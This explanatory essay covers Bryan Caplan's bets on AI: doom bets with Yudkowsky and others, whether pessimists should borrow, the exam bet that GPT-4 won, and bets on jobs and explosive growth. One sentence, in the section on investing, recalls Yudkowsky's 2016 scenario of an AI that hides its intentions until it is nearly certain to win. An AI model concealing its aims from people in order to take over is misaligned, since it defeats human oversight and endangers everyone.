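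Caplan winning the bet would not refute Yudkowsky either. In a March 2016 comment on Caplan's blog, Yudkowsky refused to name a year for AGI and said that nobody else had good knowledge of it either. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before Fermi oversaw the first working reactor. Yudkowsky gave a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He chose this range partly because he thought he could do very little in less than eight years.

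Survival to 2030 would be only weak evidence for Caplan's view, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose Yudkowsky had been certain of doom and had spread its probability evenly over those 32 years. He would have given survival to 2030 about an 81% chance. Caplan gives it nearly 100%, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's. Survival through 2027 would be stronger evidence against Colbourn's view. He put roughly even odds on having to repay Grilo, so survival would be about twice as likely on Grilo's view as on his.

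The evidence can also run in only one direction. If Caplan loses, nobody will be around to add the loss to his record.

The same 2016 comment contains a forecast that would make a better test. Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AGI could match people at everything an hour's conversation can test. He would even be surprised if AI got that far before the world ended. This forecast has no fixed date, so a capable but harmless AI would count against him, while a delay in AI progress would not.

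A reader of Caplan's 2017 post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance that he has to pay is 1%. The bet depends on how dangerous such an AI would be, regardless of when it arrives, but it may never be settled.

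### Should pessimists be borrowing?

Caplan ended his post about Colbourn by accusing AI doomers of not taking their pessimism seriously. He says he has never met one who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy his last years, though people who did take it seriously "obviously would".

How much people who fear doom should borrow depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose someone would value spending a dollar now and spending it in 2030 equally if there were no risk of doom. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of doom over the term of Colbourn's bet with Caplan, he gains on average from borrowing only if the real interest rate is below about 3% a year. At a 50% chance, the limit is about 20%. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against people who think doom is probable within a few years, but weak against those who think it is merely possible.

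Many worried people hold the weaker view. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as writing that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks this fear is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he accepts that Coxon can presumably report what many of his colleagues think. A colleague who puts the chance at 10% has good reason to be alarmed, but would still be foolish to accept the terms Colbourn did.

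Large debts also create a problem that a $200 debt doesn't. If a pessimist sets aside enough to repay twice what he received, he has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. If he spends everything, he may have to default. One participant in the discussion of Grilo's bet slightly overstated the problem by concluding that betting on doom can help only someone who plans to run out of money before repayment is due. A pessimist could repay out of later earnings, but the problem explains why a sincere one who doesn't want to default might not borrow as much as he can.

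Caplan also assumes that pessimists would spend the money on enjoying themselves, but Colbourn wanted it to help prevent the disaster. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the prominent pessimists are at least consistent, because they devote much of their time and money to trying to stop AI. One reader added that someone who gives the world a 5% chance of surviving should still plan for that outcome, because he will want his retirement savings if it happens.

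In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Tyler Cowen advises AI pessimists to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay off if share prices crash. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, well before everyone dies, when the options would pay off.

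Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, explains why worried people may sensibly buy shares instead. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this might lead to extinction. The second belief shapes the policies they want, but the first matters more for their investments. They have mostly given him optimistic advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and it paid off well. For an investor, he says, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing that their advice is so hard to tell apart from an optimist's.

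Yglesias was answering Cowen, but his argument also weakens Caplan's. Someone who expects a boom and a modest chance of disaster has good reason to own shares, but no strong reason to live on borrowed money. Cowen's options would suit a pessimist who expects visible trouble before the disaster, but they wouldn't help Yudkowsky, who in 2016 described an AI that hides its intentions until it is almost certain to win.

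There is also direct evidence against judging sincerity by spending. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, research finds that people with fatal diagnoses change their financial behavior surprisingly little, apart from medical costs, yet nobody concludes that they don't believe their doctors. The post still says pessimists would be more convincing if they had at least considered what their views imply for their own lives, and it suggests that they bet on intermediate developments rather than on doom itself.

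## What did the exam bet show, and what does Caplan expect AI to do to jobs and growth?

Caplan had already made a bet on an intermediate development, and it has gone badly for him. In January 2023, soon after his colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students, Caplan tried ChatGPT on the midterm from his fall 2022 labor economics class. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In the post that Barnett quotes, Caplan called the software only a little amazing and said the grade reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the AI's best work.

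Scott Aaronson told him this was like calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games in ten. Caplan admitted that he would be celebrating if one of his children had written ChatGPT, but he couldn't get excited about it yet. Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, was more impressed by how much the software had improved. Ten years earlier, a program could rarely give a coherent answer to an economics question. Barnett challenged Caplan to bet on the next six years.

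### Five As out of six

By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its work as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each. Caplan owes Barnett $500 if it earns an A or A- on at least five, and wins $500 from him otherwise.

Because Caplan does the grading, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist they both accept, if he suspects a flawed exam or an unfair grade. That economist can throw out the exam and substitute the next most recent one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is canceled. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, and the terms allow for expected inflation. If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the money.

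Caplan defended his side of the bet with his estimate that 95% of new technologies disappoint, which makes the starting odds against any one of them 19 to 1. AI fandom looked to him like mass hysteria, and he cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people overrate whatever they are thinking about.

A reader answered that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world. Another pointed out on Bet On It that a base rate is only a starting point. Moving from 19-to-1 odds against a breakthrough to even odds requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if the technology is a real breakthrough as if it isn't. Someone replied that AI's progress over the previous couple of years was far more than enough evidence.

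A simpler problem was that Caplan's 95% is about technologies that fall short of their promoters' promises, while the bet was about exam grades. An AI could ace every midterm at George Mason and still fall short of those promises. The recent pace of improvement in language models was more relevant to a forecast about grades, and it favored Barnett.

### GPT-4 takes the midterm, and then another

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett gave it the same exam and, trying to imitate Caplan's nitpicky grading, gave it a 66. The cutoff for an A was 60. A reader named Collin Gray then ran the exam again, and Caplan himself graded the answers. He gave them a 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He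 admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

One exam changed Caplan's view a great deal. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each of six independent exams, it will get at least five As 7 times in 64, or about 11%. On that assumption, Caplan was about 89% likely to win a bet made at even odds. Barnett's real chances were better, because an AI good enough for one exam is probably good enough for the others. After GPT-4, Caplan gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, roughly what he would have if the AI's chance of an A on each exam were 90%. Even that estimate may have been too high, because Barnett could wait for a better model.

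Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his January post, which contained the exam and his suggested answers. Knowledgeable friends assured him that it didn't. To check, he gave GPT-4 the midterm from a new course, Economic Problems and Public Policies, which had no earlier exams and which he had never discussed online. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, where an A began at 50. The exam is headed Fall 2023, which must be a mistake, because he described the result in an interview published in April 2023.

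The first question describes a pandemic that will destroy 1,000,000 life-years if the government does nothing and 200,000 if it acts decisively. Decisive action also lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The task is to find how large the population must be before acting does more harm than good. Action saves 800,000 life-years and takes 0.01 of a life-year from each person, so the harm equals the benefit at 80 million people. GPT-4 set out this calculation and got 15 out of 15.

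One of Caplan's readers gave Microsoft's Bing Chat a version of the question with different numbers, a 10% loss of quality against 732 life-years saved. Bing Chat failed to find the answer, 7,320 people. Gray then gave the altered question to GPT-4, which answered it correctly. He said he had used no special prompting on the exam either.

Other questions depended more on knowing what Caplan thinks. He took five points off an answer about whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to do the most good per dollar, should fund a universal basic income. GPT-4 had written that this "might not have the same impact" as targeted giving, which Caplan called a gross understatement. It had also missed what he considers the real purpose of a basic income experiment, convincing believers that the idea is misguided. Several readers complained that the questions were loaded and that anyone could pass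 by paraphrasing a few of his blog posts. They are partly right, because GPT-4 couldn't have copied answers to a new exam but could have known the opinions Caplan has been publishing since 2005. His students could have read the same posts, though, and none of them beat GPT-4.

GPT-4 was weaker when it had to reason from supply and demand. One question on the labor exam was whether car mechanics' wages will rise if the government starts licensing them and this doesn't improve their work. Caplan's answer is that they must, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and leaves demand unchanged. GPT-4 got this wrong for both him and Barnett, and Caplan gave it 3 out of 10.

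That weakness may explain why GPT-4 did much worse on an exam by Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, scoring 4 out of 90 in 2023. On Caplan's midterm, the same model had earned full marks for explaining what Landsburg thinks about immigration. Landsburg's result is now out of date, since Aaronson expects AI to prove theorems without his help, which is much harder than undergraduate economics.

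In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that an AI had now earned the five As the bet required. GPT-4 had in fact sat only two of his exams, but Caplan agreed that he would probably lose and said he was hoping to get lucky. That summer, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. Caplan doesn't appear to have conceded or paid since then, and formally he doesn't have to until an AI that Barnett has selected takes all six exams.

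Caplan's theory of education implies that the result shouldn't matter very much to the economy. He argues in *The Case Against Education* that schooling mostly certifies qualities students already have, and that employers like good grades because the people who get them tend to be clever and hardworking, not because the coursework is useful. A good grade doesn't necessarily show the same things about an AI. One of his readers made a similar point when the bet began, saying that what AIs do in school overlaps very little with the skills they need on the job.

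Caplan revised his economic forecast by a limited amount. He told The Guardian that AI's effects would be much bigger and sooner than he had thought, but that he had expected so little that they could be ten times as big "and still not be huge". He said telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe, and electricity took decades to spread. He also remembered years when the backspace key didn't work in email, a problem you might expect someone to fix in three minutes.

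### Hot dogs and buns

Caplan has written little about automation, and what he has written is standard textbook economics. One question on the labor midterm quotes the economist Paul Krugman's remark that higher productivity in an industry can easily reduce employment there. Caplan's suggested answer is that employment then rises elsewhere and overall living standards go up, though not everyone gains. He refers students to Krugman's imaginary economy, which makes only hot dogs and buns.

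Suppose there are 120 workers, each able to make one hot dog or one bun an hour, and customers always want the two together. With 60 workers making hot dogs and 60 making buns, the economy produces 60 complete meals an hour. Then a machine doubles what each hot dog worker can make. If 40 workers stay in hot dogs and 80 make buns, output rises by a third, to 80 meals an hour. A third of the hot dog jobs are gone, but all 120 workers still have work.

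To show that real economies behave like this, Caplan offers a do-it-yourself test in Econlib's *Technological Unemployment* (2019). He asks readers to sketch the level of technology since 1948 and then look up the American unemployment rate. If technology were an important cause of unemployment, the two lines would look alike, and they don't. Critics in the comments replied that the test can't show what unemployment would have been without the technology. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, the weakness Cowen discovered after losing his unemployment bet. One reader noted that 97.3% of prime-age men were in the labor force in 1960, compared with about 89% by the late 2010s. Another answered that women's participation rose over much of the same period.

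The most useful exchange was about how quickly jobs would disappear. Mark Bahner, a persistent critic in the comments, expected driverless delivery vehicles to eliminate most American retail jobs within two decades. Another commenter put these jobs at about 5% of employment, so losing all of them over 20 years would displace 0.25% of the workforce a year. By the same arithmetic, the long decline of farming displaced between 0.33% and 0.57% a year without causing lasting mass unemployment among farmhands.

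But the farmhands moved into jobs that tractors couldn't do, just as the hot dog workers find jobs only because the machine can't make buns. Bahner asked what would happen if visitors from the future could do any job as well as we can for less than a dollar an hour. Why wouldn't they take all the jobs, including the new ones?

Economists usually answer with comparative advantage, which Caplan's midterm also covers. In his example, an American worker makes more steel and more meals per hour than a Mexican worker, yet both gain if the American concentrates on steel and buys meals from the Mexican. People could likewise specialize in the work where AI's advantage is smallest. But *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage guarantees only that some human labor will be worth something. It doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, or who will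 get the gains.

Caplan comes closest to an answer in his arguments with Hanson. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* quotes Caplan's summary of Hanson's view that intelligent machines will push wages down to subsistence for both people and robots. On this view, people will still consume far more than they do now, because they will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan's slogan for this was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep people poor. ThinkProgress replied that the slogan really means plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, as Karl Marx had predicted.

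Caplan made the same point in the *Age of Em* dispute when he compared jobless humans to General Motors' majority shareholders. But most people aren't majority shareholders of anything. According to figures Bahner cited, the poorest fifth of Americans had a median wealth of about minus $6,000 and the next fifth had about $7,000, so they could live off robots only if somebody gave them some.

Caplan doesn't oppose that in principle. In a 2022 interview about his essay collection *Labor Econ Versus the World*, he told Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, that anyone who wants the poor to consume more should redistribute money directly instead of regulating employment. But he also said that unemployment makes people miserable even when their income is fully replaced, because a job gives them company, an identity and a purpose. If he's right, a share in the robots would solve only part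 of the problem.

AI hasn't yet tested his argument that severely. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and Peter McCrory, who works for the AI company Anthropic, said he saw no significant effect of AI on the labor market so far. Fortune (2026) reports his finding that unemployment hadn't risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's AI than among other workers.

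Studies of young workers are less reassuring, and their results conflict. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and thinks AI may be part of the reason. By contrast, a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

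The disagreement is partly about data. Brynjolfsson's group has worked with payroll records, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a public survey. The survey's sample is too small to measure narrow age groups well, so it could easily miss problems confined to people in their early twenties. The evidence fits Caplan's view for the workforce as a whole, but it comes from a period when people still had plenty of other work to do.

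### Thirty percent in a year, or fourfold by 2044

Caplan has bet more money on growth than on exams. His second bet with Barnett, from July 2023, concerns gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real output in any single year exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%. Because the comparison is with the peak, a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The payout depends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If Barnett wins, Caplan pays him what $2,000 invested in the index in July 2023 would then be worth. If Barnett loses, he pays Caplan what $500 invested at the same time would be worth. The bet is off if either man dies before it is settled.

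At four to one, Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 20%. But payment in shares makes the terms better for him than those odds suggest. Suppose the index would rise tenfold in an AI boom but only fourfold without one. Caplan would then pay $20,000 if he lost and receive $2,000 if he won, so Barnett would need only a 9% chance to break even. Caplan accepted payment in shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in the rich world that Barnett expects.

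Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Raising a human worker takes decades, but anyone with enough hardware can copy software cheaply, and the copies can help improve the next generation. He accepts that physical limits will eventually slow this process, but perhaps only once growth is extremely high by today's standards.

Caplan replies by pointing to the bottlenecks he had raised against Hanson, and considers the political ones the worst. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits, and he expects regulation to stifle AI as it has stifled nuclear power. He also denies that a clever enough AI could persuade regulators to relent, because he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive anything can be.

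But Barnett needs only 30% growth, not a doubling of output, though 30% is still about ten times the usual rate. One reader suggested that countries that resisted AI would fall behind those that welcomed it. This helps Barnett less than it seems to, because if a country with a fifth of world output deregulated while everyone else kept growing at 3%, its economy would have to grow by about 138% in a year to lift the world total by 30%. A much smaller jump would be enough only after several years of rapid growth had given the country a much larger share of world output.

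Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. His bet with Caplan covers both outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, the world's real output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with American consumer prices. One reader noted on Bet On It that these stakes make sense for Karnofsky if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six.

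Caplan is the judge, and he must go by actual world output, even if official statistics miss it. Things AIs built in outer space for their own purposes would count. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody pays, but the bet will still have an official winner. Tabarrok is first in line to decide if Caplan can't. The disaster half of the bet is therefore worth less to Karnofsky, since he can collect only if he and Caplan both survive. But the terms don't require AI to be the cause, so he would also win if a nuclear war halved world output.

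Output has to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3% it would rise by only about 80%. Caplan could therefore lose to Karnofsky but beat Barnett if growth held steady at 8%, and the reverse could happen if a single explosive year came just before the deadline.

Other doubters have since accepted the odds that Caplan gave Barnett, on terms that are much easier for believers in growth to meet. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll is on the other side.

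The exam didn't change Caplan's wider forecast. In his post on the Karnofsky bet, he still expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. The comparison is about size as well as speed, because neither made the world economy grow by 30% in a year. Karnofsky doesn't dispute the record, and believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in human history. Caplan is again relying on a base rate, but this time it is for the same outcome he is betting on.
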